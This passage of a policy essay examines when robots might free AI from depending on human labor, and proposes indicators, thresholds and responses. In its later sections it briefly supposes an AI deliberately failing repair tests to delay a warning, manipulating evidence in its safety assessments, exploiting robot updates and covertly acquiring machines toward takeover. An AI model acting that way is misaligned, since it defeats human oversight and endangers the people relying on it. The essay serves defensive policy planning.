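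These examples show that some machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. They are weaker evidence about the humanoids now on sale, because engineers designed the manipulators and surgical robots for particular jobs. Lee argues against the overhang by pointing to weak hands, short battery life and frequent repairs. If a motor in a robot's elbow wears out after a week, better software won't make the robot worth buying. Lee conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned equipment for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. But people would have to install that equipment, so the change would not be sudden.

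Robots would wear out faster once they became useful, because they would work longer hours. Suppose a humanoid can run for 5,000 hours before it needs replacing. It would last almost seven years if its owner demonstrated it for two hours a day, but only 42 weeks if it worked 120 hours a week. A fleet of these robots could provide a burst of labor, but factories would have to replace the whole fleet within a year to sustain it.

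### One robot, two controllers

A direct test would be to have the same robot do the same job twice, once under an expert's remote control and once under its own software. If the expert does much better, the robot's body is capable of more than its software achieves. If both do badly, the body is probably the limit.

A few studies allow this kind of comparison. In *Teleopit* (2026), a humanoid put a bottle in a box, first under human control and then with software trained on recordings of those trials. *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a robot hand on harder tasks, including turning objects between its fingers and using a hammer and a screwdriver.

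The broadest comparison comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where one simulated robot does 100 household tasks. People recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by controlling the robot remotely, and the software gets 1.5 times their average time to complete it. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that came second.

| Test | Success under human control | Success with its own software |
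|---|---|---|
| Bottle in a box (*Teleopit*) | 96% | 90% and 95% (two programs) |
| Turning objects and using tools (Li and colleagues) | 0–6% with ordinary interfaces, 75% with a better one | 40–73% on three shortened tasks |
| 100 simulated household tasks (He and colleagues) | 200 demonstrations of each task | 41.2% |

On the bottle task, software trained specifically for that task came close to the human operators, which leaves little room for an overhang. The gap seems wider when one system has to do many different jobs, as in the BEHAVIOR Challenge, so any large overhang is probably there. A good operator can try an unfamiliar repair with a robot straight away, while most robot software needs demonstrations first.

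The gap in the simulator is also closing quickly. The winner of the 2025 challenge scored 0.260 on a scale that gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, and the 2026 runner-up scored 0.615. The scores aren't exactly comparable, because the 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and a tighter time limit, and they don't account for the wear that physical robots suffer.

### When the remote control is the problem

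The results for the robot hand show how easily the test can make a capable hand look incapable. Operators almost always failed when they used three ordinary kinds of remote control. The same hand succeeded three times out of four when Li and colleagues let the operator choose where the fingertips and the object should go, while trained software worked out how to move the fingers.

Speed comparisons have the same weakness, because much of the difference may come from the controls rather than the robot. In *Pixel* (2026), people using their own hands worked 4.2 to 6.2 times as fast as people controlling a robot. In *TouchBridge* (2026), people also recorded demonstrations substantially faster by hand than by remote control. But in *Universal Manipulation Exoskeleton* (2026), operators flipped boxes at 71% of the speed of people using their hands when the controls let them feel the forces on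 the robot's arms, and at about 22% without that feedback. Kota, Reardon and Colgate (2026), in *The Missing Touch*, found that reproducing the pattern of contact on the operator's fingertip also made remote work faster and more consistent.

Even an expert with good controls may not show everything a robot's body can do. In *SAPS* (2026), a user study of shared control, people corrected the software's movements while it ran. On a real robot, the two together succeeded more often than either did alone.

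Sometimes a robot's body is the limit. *A Controlled Comparison of Manual and Teleoperated Intraocular Instrument Motion* (2026) tested an eye surgery robot that took about three times as long as a person working by hand. Its joints lose the necessary accuracy if they turn faster than 1.5 degrees per second, which no software update would fix. The people's hands reached 14.4 degrees per second.

A fair test should therefore try several kinds of remote control, including shared control, and record how often the robot's motors reach their limits while the operator is asking for more. It should measure both success rate and finished work per hour, and run for weeks so that wear shows up. Most of these studies used research arms and hands, so it would be especially useful to test the humanoids that companies are shipping in large numbers, on jobs such as replacing a pump.

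### Copying a controller is cheaper than running it

The clearest sign that control can improve suddenly also comes from the BEHAVIOR Challenge. In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) replaced their trained robot software with GPT-6 Astra on 14 tasks where the software was weak. The average score rose from 0.108 to 0.639, although the simulated body stayed the same.

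Astra had practiced the tasks beforehand. It could save and restore the simulation, compare its movements with human demonstrations, and write notes for later attempts. Nobody retrained the model. The comparison somewhat favors Astra, because the team chose the tasks partly by where it had done better in trials. The team also spent its last ten days rebuilding the tools through which Astra saw and moved. The team found that these changes mattered more than the wording of Astra's instructions, so a better model may not be able to use a robot's abilities without some engineering for that robot.

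The simulation paused whenever Astra was thinking, but a real object would keep falling. A typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times as long as the robot's movements alone, and cost tens of dollars. At $20 per attempt, each with a little over two minutes of movement, an hour of robot motion would cost about $540. Controlling 60,000 robots this way for 120 hours a week would cost nearly $4 billion a week.

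This price will probably fall fast, as the price of a given level of AI ability usually does. A slow model can also be used to train a faster one. Larchenko and colleagues turned the trained software's failures into recovery exercises lasting 15 to 30 seconds, and Astra solved every one they tried. Recordings of these successes could be used to train software cheap enough to run on every robot. The team ran out of time to do this, so how long it would take is unknown. Until then, the improvement would mostly benefit valuable work that can be done slowly, such as a repair that an owner would happily wait an hour for.

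### How much work could the existing fleet do?

If an advance in control let all of the roughly 60,000 humanoids made by September 2026 work 120 hours a week at 40% of a person's pace, they would do the work of 72,000 people with 40-hour weeks (60,000 × 120 × 0.4 ÷ 40). By comparison, the 4,000 or so humanoids that went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026 now do the work of 1,600 people if they work 40 hours a week at the same pace.

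It would hardly affect AI's dependence on people. Cotra guessed that AI needs tens of millions of workers, and 72,000 is less than 1% of even 10 million. The 72,000 figure is also generous, because many of the robots are small research models, most humanoids run for only two or three hours on a charge, and the calculation assumes that the robots need no human help.

The same advance would matter more if it came later. The table assumes that all the robots still work and run 120 hours a week. The 2030 figures count robots shipped from 2026 onward.

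| Date and growth path | Humanoids | Workers replaced at 40% of human pace | At full human pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 60,000 | 72,000 | 180,000 |
| End of 2027, shipments doubling every six months | 270,000 | 320,000 | 810,000 |
| End of 2030, Smart Analytics Global's forecast | 1.1 million | 1.3 million | 3.3 million |
| End of 2030, Bank of America's forecast | 2.4 million | 2.9 million | 7.2 million |
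| End of 2030, shipments doubling every six months | 17 million | 20 million | 51 million |

Sales of humanoid robots that can't yet do much are good evidence of how large a sudden jump could be, though weak evidence that human labor is becoming unnecessary.

Most of the 5 million industrial robots are already in use, so only the extra work that better software would allow counts as overhang. If each robot could do another 20 hours of human work a week, together they could do the work of 2.5 million people, about 35 times as many as the humanoids could replace. The 20 hours is a guess, and many of the robots would first need cameras or different tools.

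Nearly all of that work would also have to be within reach of arms that are bolted in place. They could assemble more parts or handle more varied products, but they couldn't repair a power line or replace the crew at a mine. They might reduce AI's dependence on human labor mainly by helping factories build robots that can move around.

Ordinary vehicles add to the reserve too. The owner of the Bagdad copper mine converted its existing trucks to drive themselves, and others could do the same with excavators and cranes. But people have to fit each machine with sensors and controls, which takes much longer than sending out a software update.

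### Turning car factories into robot factories

A second route would be to build more robots instead of making better use of existing ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described it in an interview with Rodriguez recorded in September 2025. He thinks superintelligent AI would learn to operate robots very quickly, and that producing enough of them would be "more of a bottleneck". A company with such an AI could buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots from similar components. He has in mind mining robots, construction robots and autonomous vehicles as well as humanoids.

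The car industry is large enough to matter. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year. If a robot took about as much factory capacity as a car, converting a tenth of the industry would yield 9 million robots a year. If each robot worked 120 hours a week at a person's pace, one year's output could do the work of 27 million people working 40-hour weeks, which is on the scale of Cotra's guess.

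Kokotajlo compares this to wartime conversion. American carmakers stopped building civilian cars in early 1942 and switched to military production, so an industry can change direction quickly when a government insists on it. Reaching full output took longer. Ford began building a new bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, in 1941, rather than converting an existing factory. The plant employed tens of thousands of people and reached its peak rate of about one bomber an hour only in 1944.

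Robots would be harder to mass-produce than bombers in some ways. Ford was making a bomber that already flew, whereas nobody has yet proved a general-purpose robot in ordinary work. Car factories have presses, paint shops and assembly lines, but they don't make robot hands or precision screws. At ten screws per robot, building 9 million humanoids a year would take 90 million screws, about 180 times as many as the 50,000 humanoids expected in 2026 would need. Binder notes that the machine tools needed to build more robots are also in short supply. Forethought expects that even a perfect humanoid design would take years to reach production in the millions.

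AI might shorten these delays by redesigning the robots around parts that car suppliers already make. It could also direct the people doing the conversion, and Kokotajlo imagines it coaching unskilled workers through each step by phone. Even so, a conversion would probably take at least a year or two, and people would do most of the work at first. Tesla's conversion of its Fremont plant should give an early idea of how long a conversion takes without superintelligent help.

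### Forecasts that moved in three months

How soon control could improve depends partly on general progress in AI, and forecasts of that progress changed abruptly in late 2026. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their expectations had hardly moved. Kokotajlo then gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029, meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

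Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected it to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The main reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

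The forecast moved this far mainly because of one piece of evidence, so it could move back. It also concerns research and office work, and applies to robots only if the intelligence needed for that work carries over to controlling a body. Binder expects it to, because an AI that could do every remote job would need real-time control and an understanding of how objects move. Astra's results in the simulator give this view some support.

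If Binder and the forecasters are both right, software that can control humanoid robots well could arrive while there are still few robots to run it. At the end of 2027, 270,000 humanoids could do the work of at most about 810,000 people, so AI would still depend on human labor while factories built more robots. If the software took until 2030 and shipments kept doubling every six months, the robots already built could do the work of 51 million people, which may be more than AI needs. Slower progress in software would therefore give people more time to prepare, but it could also make the change much more sudden.

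## How could these indicators trigger warnings and policy?

If the change could be that sudden, governments would need to decide how to respond before it began. A trigger is a threshold, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to act when it is crossed. To set one, a government has to choose what to measure, what level counts as a warning, who collects the numbers and who must respond. Robot statistics are already collected, and the IFR publishes its counts once a year (IFR, 2026), but no government has to act when they rise.

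### How much time would a warning give?

Let s be the share of the human labor AI needs that robots already do, and let g be the factor by which that share grows each year. The time until robots do all of it is

T = ln(1 ÷ s) ÷ ln g.

A robot workforce at 1% of the needed size that triples every year reaches 100% in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3).

| Share when the warning comes | Doubling yearly | Tripling yearly | Quadrupling yearly |
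|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.0 years | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |
| 1% | 6.6 years | 4.2 years | 3.3 years |
| 10% | 3.3 years | 2.1 years | 1.7 years |

These times are closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because growth may slow and robots that work enough hours in total may still be unable to do the last few jobs.

Delays in publishing statistics reduce the time left to respond. IFR published its 2024 figures in September 2025, when they were nearly nine months old, and they were 21 months old by the time the next report replaced them. A workforce that triples every year grows almost sevenfold in 21 months. If the latest report put it at 1%, it could already be near 7%, with about two and a half years left instead of 4.2. The EU's AI Act took longer than two and a half years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024.

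A government can instead work backward from the time it needs. If the data are D years old and a response takes R years, the threshold should be no higher than

s = g^−(D + R).

With yearly tripling, data a year old and three years to respond, that is about 1.2% (3⁻⁴). With yearly quadrupling, it is 0.4%.

A hardware overhang, in which robots exist but lack the software to do more work, could make the warning far shorter. If AI depends on the labor of 20 million people, the humanoids now in factories and warehouses do perhaps 0.008% of the work it needs. With good control software, all existing humanoids could do about 0.36%. A software advance could therefore raise the share 45-fold before anyone built another robot. If the share otherwise tripled every year, this jump would cut the time until robots could do all the work from 8.6 years to 5.1.

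If the same advance came when 17 million humanoids already existed, there might be almost no time left, and a trigger based on the work robots were already doing would give little or no warning. Some triggers must therefore use tests of what robots can do and counts of how many exist.

### False alarms and missed warnings

A false alarm could hold back useful machines for nothing, and a missed warning could leave people unprepared for a loss of control over AI. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes that safety measures should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying AI's benefits. In symbols, a government should act when

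p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability that the danger is real, L is the damage it would do, r is the share of that damage the response would prevent, and C is the cost of responding.

Suppose the damage would be $1 trillion. A reporting rule that costs $100 million and prevents 1% of it is worthwhile if the danger is more than 1% likely. Limits on robot factories that cost $50 billion and prevent 20% are worthwhile only if the danger is more than 25% likely. Governments should therefore take cheap steps on weak evidence and expensive ones only on strong evidence. Human extinction would be far worse than a trillion-dollar loss, which lowers both thresholds. But nobody can estimate the probability well enough to justify drastic action on this calculation alone.

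Combining measures strengthens the evidence. Suppose each measure gives a false alarm 20% of the time and misses a real change 20% of the time.

| Rule | False alarms | Missed changes |
|---|---|---|
| One measure | 20% | 20% |
| Both of two | 4% | 36% |
| Either of two | 36% | 4% |
| Any two of three | 10% | 10% |

The improvement depends on the measures' errors being independent. AgiBot's shipment total and Counterpoint's estimate of it would not count as two measures, because AgiBot cites Counterpoint. Remote operators' logs and a power company's payroll would be a much better pair, since different organizations keep them for different purposes.

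### An illustrative three-level scheme

The following scheme is only an illustration, and experts would need to debate every number in it. Any one measure could trigger the watch level. The alert and alarm levels would each need two measures from different collectors. Residual human labor, the number of people AI's supply chain still needs, is the hardest of the four measures to estimate.

| Measure | Collector | Watch | Alert | Alarm |
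|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar repairs that robots complete without help | Public testing laboratory | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of AI's human labor that existing robots could do with good software | Robot registry | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Supervision ratio in at least two industries AI relies on | Auditors | Below 0.1 | Below 0.02 | Below 0.002 |
| Fall in residual human labor since 2026 | Statistics agencies | 10% | 50% | 90% |

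At the watch level, companies would have to report more data. An alert would bring audits and stricter security for robot fleets. An alarm would bring limits on robot factories and much tighter safety requirements for AI. A named minister might have 30 days to carry out each response or explain publicly why not.

Low supervision ratios and falling residual human labor are stronger evidence together than separately. A supervision ratio can fall because a company gives its robots easier work, and a labor count can fall because a mine moves jobs to contractors whom statisticians don't count. Both are much less likely to fall for such reasons at once. The first two measures together would detect a hardware overhang, even if no company had yet put the robots to work.

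Humanoids are now at about 0.36% on the second measure. If shipments keep doubling every six months, humanoids will pass 1% in the second half of 2027. If the percentage then triples every year, the three thresholds would give 4.2, 2.7 and 1.3 years of warning. Annual statistics would be too slow for the last of these, so a registry would have to report monthly.

The third measure should cover only industries that AI relies on. Telexistence's convenience store robots in Tokyo probably already have a supervision ratio of 0.05 or lower, but AI doesn't depend on convenience stores.

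### Do AI companies' thresholds cover physical work?

AI companies already use triggers called if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the company must have certain protections in place or delay the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) works through the example of a model that could spread expertise in weapons of mass destruction.

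Karnofsky suggests pairing each such capability with a "limit eval", the hardest test that is practical to run. A model that fails an easier test of a skill the limit eval requires probably lacks the capability. For self-sufficiency, the limit eval might be keeping a small power station running for six months with nobody on site, and replacing an unfamiliar pump would be an easier test to try first. Karnofsky's own six capabilities leave out physical work because he considers AI that acts only through a computer, as a remote employee would.

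Among leading companies' policies, a threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to covering physical automation. It concerns AI that could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. It considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automation doubled the pace of AI progress. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled suggests that the second condition may be close. Faster AI research would probably lead to better robot software, so this threshold could give some early warning, but it wouldn't show how many robots were available to run it.

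Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets thresholds for biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. Neither framework has a threshold for physical work. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Self-sufficient AI would probably meet all of these criteria except measurability, and a standard repair test would make it easier to measure.

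Even a willing company could track only some of these indicators. OpenAI can test whether its model can guide a robot through a repair, but that test wouldn't show whether the world's copper mines have enough robots. It therefore makes sense to include the capability test in company frameworks, while governments would have to track everything else.

Google's framework includes a useful idea for governments. It sets "alert thresholds" far enough below the dangerous level that a model should not cross the gap before the next assessment. If testing shows models are improving faster than expected, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. A robot testing laboratory could do the same.

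### Would anyone act?

The best evidence that a threshold can change a company's behavior comes from August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the company's critical threshold for cybersecurity. Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the AI activity it covered.

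OpenAI was responding both to the threshold and to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, but it accepted delays without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous. A robot trigger could work the same way, with a threshold counting as crossed once testers can no longer rule out that it has been.

Other cases are less encouraging. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was getting harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in its first policy to pause if it could not put protections in place in time. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Zvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that nothing in the new version is a commitment.

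*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that AI has already shown several of the warning signs people might have chosen in 2020, such as apparently deceptive behavior, and that companies should now pause as if they had committed to do so when those signs appeared. This argument is easier to make because the signs were chosen in hindsight, but it is still a fair warning that people get used to each new ability as it arrives.

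METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that eight of the 12 company policies it compares include conditions for halting development. A company usually decides for itself whether it has met them. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticizes Google for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability. A trigger would be more reliable if one body ran the tests and another had a legal duty to respond.

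GovAI notes that company frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. Lawmakers could build on these laws by requiring the largest developers to add a test of physical work to their frameworks, which would be much quicker than creating a new system.

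### Robot rules in China, Europe and the United States

China has gone furthest in tracking individual robots. In May 2026 it introduced a 29-digit code for every humanoid, identifying the country, company, model and individual machine. CGTN (2026) reports a rule of "no code, no market access" for robots sold or used in China. Makers must also recall robots with common defects. More than 100 companies had signed up, and over 28,000 robots had codes, probably most of those Chinese companies had shipped by then.

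Unitree has connected all its robots to the registry. The same standard requires a repair company that replaces a key part to have authorization and retest the robot. eWeek's *China Assigns Digital Identity Codes to Thousands of Humanoid Robots* describes the platform as a real-time log rather than a list of serial numbers.

The registry could settle the disagreements over how many humanoids exist. If officials also recorded each robot's working hours and the human help it received, the registry could supply two of the four measures in the scheme. But it covers only humanoids, not the excavators, machine tools and driverless trucks that AI would also need.

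China's industry ministry has also drafted a plan for at least 100 humanoid robot standards by 2028, including methods for grading what the robots can do, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). A national grading test could provide the capability data needed for a trigger, especially if it included repairs. The plan is mainly meant to help the industry grow, though it also covers safety and ethics.

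The United States and Europe have no equivalent registry, and the EU AI Act does not require makers to identify individual robots, according to The Next Web's *China is giving every humanoid robot a 29-character ID code*. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will require makers to protect safety software from tampering and record changes to it. These rules are useful for fleet security, but they were written to prevent injuries and won't show how many workers a robot has replaced.

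American policy has focused on where robots are made. The government banned foreign-made humanoids in July 2026, according to AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026). The House passed a bill that same month to stop the military from using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026). In October, President Trump declared that robot imports threatened national security and ordered trade talks. EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026) reports that officials have 180 days to describe their progress. Tariffs could follow, according to Stan's *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (2026).

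These measures could even speed up the end of AI's dependence on people by encouraging American companies to build more robot factories. But they show that a government will treat robots as a security matter when it sees a threat. The officials who now study imports could also collect data on unattended work.

### Who could demand the missing numbers?

| Missing number | Who could supply it | Who could require it |
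|---|---|---|
| Hours per unit and smallest crew at chip factories, power stations and mines | Site operators | Statistics agencies and safety regulators |
| Human help per hour of robot work | Robot makers and remote operators | Robot registries |
| Human hours in each robot, including its parts | Makers and their suppliers | Governments that buy or subsidize robots |
| Success at unfamiliar repairs | Independent testers | Public AI testing institutes |

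Governments could collect some of this data without new laws. American mines already report hours worked to a federal safety agency, which could ask how many of those hours people spent operating, repairing or supervising driverless machines. MERICS reports that some Chinese provinces and cities pay up to 30% of the cost of innovative automation projects. These governments could make the payments conditional on labor data. The US Commerce Department has used the Defense Production Act to make companies answer detailed questions about their supply chains.

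AI companies could ask each supplier to report its minimum crew. They buy so many chips and so much electricity that suppliers would find it hard to refuse. But an AI company racing to automate its suppliers has little reason to publish evidence that might lead to new rules, so governments shouldn't rely on AI companies for this data.

The hardest data to get are from other countries. The US government could survey every American chip fab and still learn little about TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, where a fall in the remaining human labor would matter most. An agreement among the few governments that host the most concentrated stages of the supply chain would provide much of the missing data.

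### Responses to match the warning

Mandatory reporting should come first because it costs little and improves later decisions. Audits of robot makers' logs and of unattended sites would follow once the reported figures became significant.

Securing robots' software updates is urgent even if AI self-sufficiency is decades away. Anyone who took over the update system of a large maker such as AgiBot might control thousands of robots at once. American lawmakers have warned that China could use connected robots for espionage and sabotage, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026). A misaligned AI could exploit insecure updates in robots from any country.

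A robot maker could require two people to approve each update, send it to 1% of the fleet first, and wait a week before updating the rest. Each robot should also have a stop switch that no update can disable. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity in its training systems if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. A robot maker could use the same rule to freeze updates.

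Limits on unattended robot factories would be much more expensive and need careful drafting. A general ban would penalize companies such as FANUC, whose unattended factories have apparently endangered nobody. A narrower rule could apply only when a factory makes robots or essential machinery, its main suppliers also run without people, and an AI system controls production. The rule might require inspectors to approve each new batch of several thousand machines.

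A law requiring factories to employ people would make AI depend on them only if they had real control, such as a power switch that the factory's machines couldn't bypass. If the law just required every factory to employ someone to press a start button, employment would rise, but an AI that could press the button itself would be no more dependent on people.

Tighter safety requirements for AI would matter most. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't cause a catastrophe through sabotage, and accepts that early versions of this argument may rely heavily on what the AI can't yet do. Some of these arguments could assume that an AI would not attack the people who maintain its power supply. After an alert, developers should have to drop that assumption and show that their systems are safe even if those systems no longer need people.

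### Gaming, secrecy and cost

Companies would try to influence the numbers. Robot makers now have reasons to exaggerate what their robots can do alone, but once a low supervision ratio could bring new rules, they might pay idle operators to keep it high. Auditors should therefore measure how much help robots actually receive rather than how many people are employed to give it.

AI systems might also interfere with the tests behind these indicators. Anthropic warns that AI may come to do much of the analysis behind its own safety assessments and could manipulate the evidence. An AI could, for example, deliberately fail a repair test to delay a warning. Testers could make this harder by training several different models on the repairs and using the best result. Counts of robots and workers would be a check that doesn't depend on an AI's cooperation.

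Chipmakers have a better reason for secrecy, since a detailed map of who does what in a fab could help a competitor copy it. Statistics agencies usually protect companies by publishing only averages, but an average that covered only the leading AI chipmaker would reveal TSMC's own figures. The agency could instead publish only which of the three levels an industry had reached. Anthropic similarly publishes its risk reports with some parts removed and aims to have outside experts review them.

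The economic objection becomes stronger as the danger approaches. Robots could make goods cheaper and take over dangerous jobs, so delay also harms people. If Binder is right that an automated economy could double in about a year, a one-year halt might cost as much as a year's output. The pressure to ignore an alarm would then be greatest just when it sounded. One answer is to make the limits take effect automatically, so that a legislature has to vote to lift them rather than to impose them. Because a halt would still be just as expensive, an alarm should require evidence from two independent measures.

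### What if only one country stops?

Competition between states is the hardest objection to answer. MERICS reports that China aims to double its manufacturing robot density by 2030, and American officials regard their own reliance on imported robots as a security threat. A country that limited its robot factories could fall behind one that did not. Anthropic made much the same argument when it stopped promising to follow its strictest recommendations alone, saying that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace.

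Commitments can instead depend on what others do. Anthropic has promised to follow some of its recommendations if it is confident that other important developers are doing the same. TIME's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* applies the idea to states, which would agree now on restrictions that begin only when AI crosses a red line. Governments may find it easier to accept limits that would not take effect immediately.

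Checking compliance might also be easier for robots than for software. A country could train an AI model in an ordinary-looking data center, but it would struggle to hide the mines, power lines and truck traffic needed to build millions of new robots. Inspectors would still need to enter these sites to learn whether people worked there. Reporting and update security don't depend on a treaty, because each country benefits from protecting its own robots. Limits on factories probably do depend on one, and they would be unlikely to last without an agreement between the United States and China.

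### If takeover comes first

An AI takeover could happen without setting off any of these triggers, since AI might seize control while it still relied on human workers. Low readings on the robot and labor indicators would therefore not justify relaxing tests for deception, hacking or manipulation.

The physical indicators could still help if investigators looked at who was acquiring the machines as well as how many there were. Cotra suggests asking how a misaligned AI would eventually become self-sufficient, because an AI attempting a takeover would be taking steps toward that, and people could watch for them. Such an AI might seek access to robot update systems, hire technicians through intermediaries or buy control of a parts supplier. A robot company that discovered an AI system secretly placing orders should report it the same day, even if all the world's robots could replace only a fraction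 of a percent of the people AI needs.
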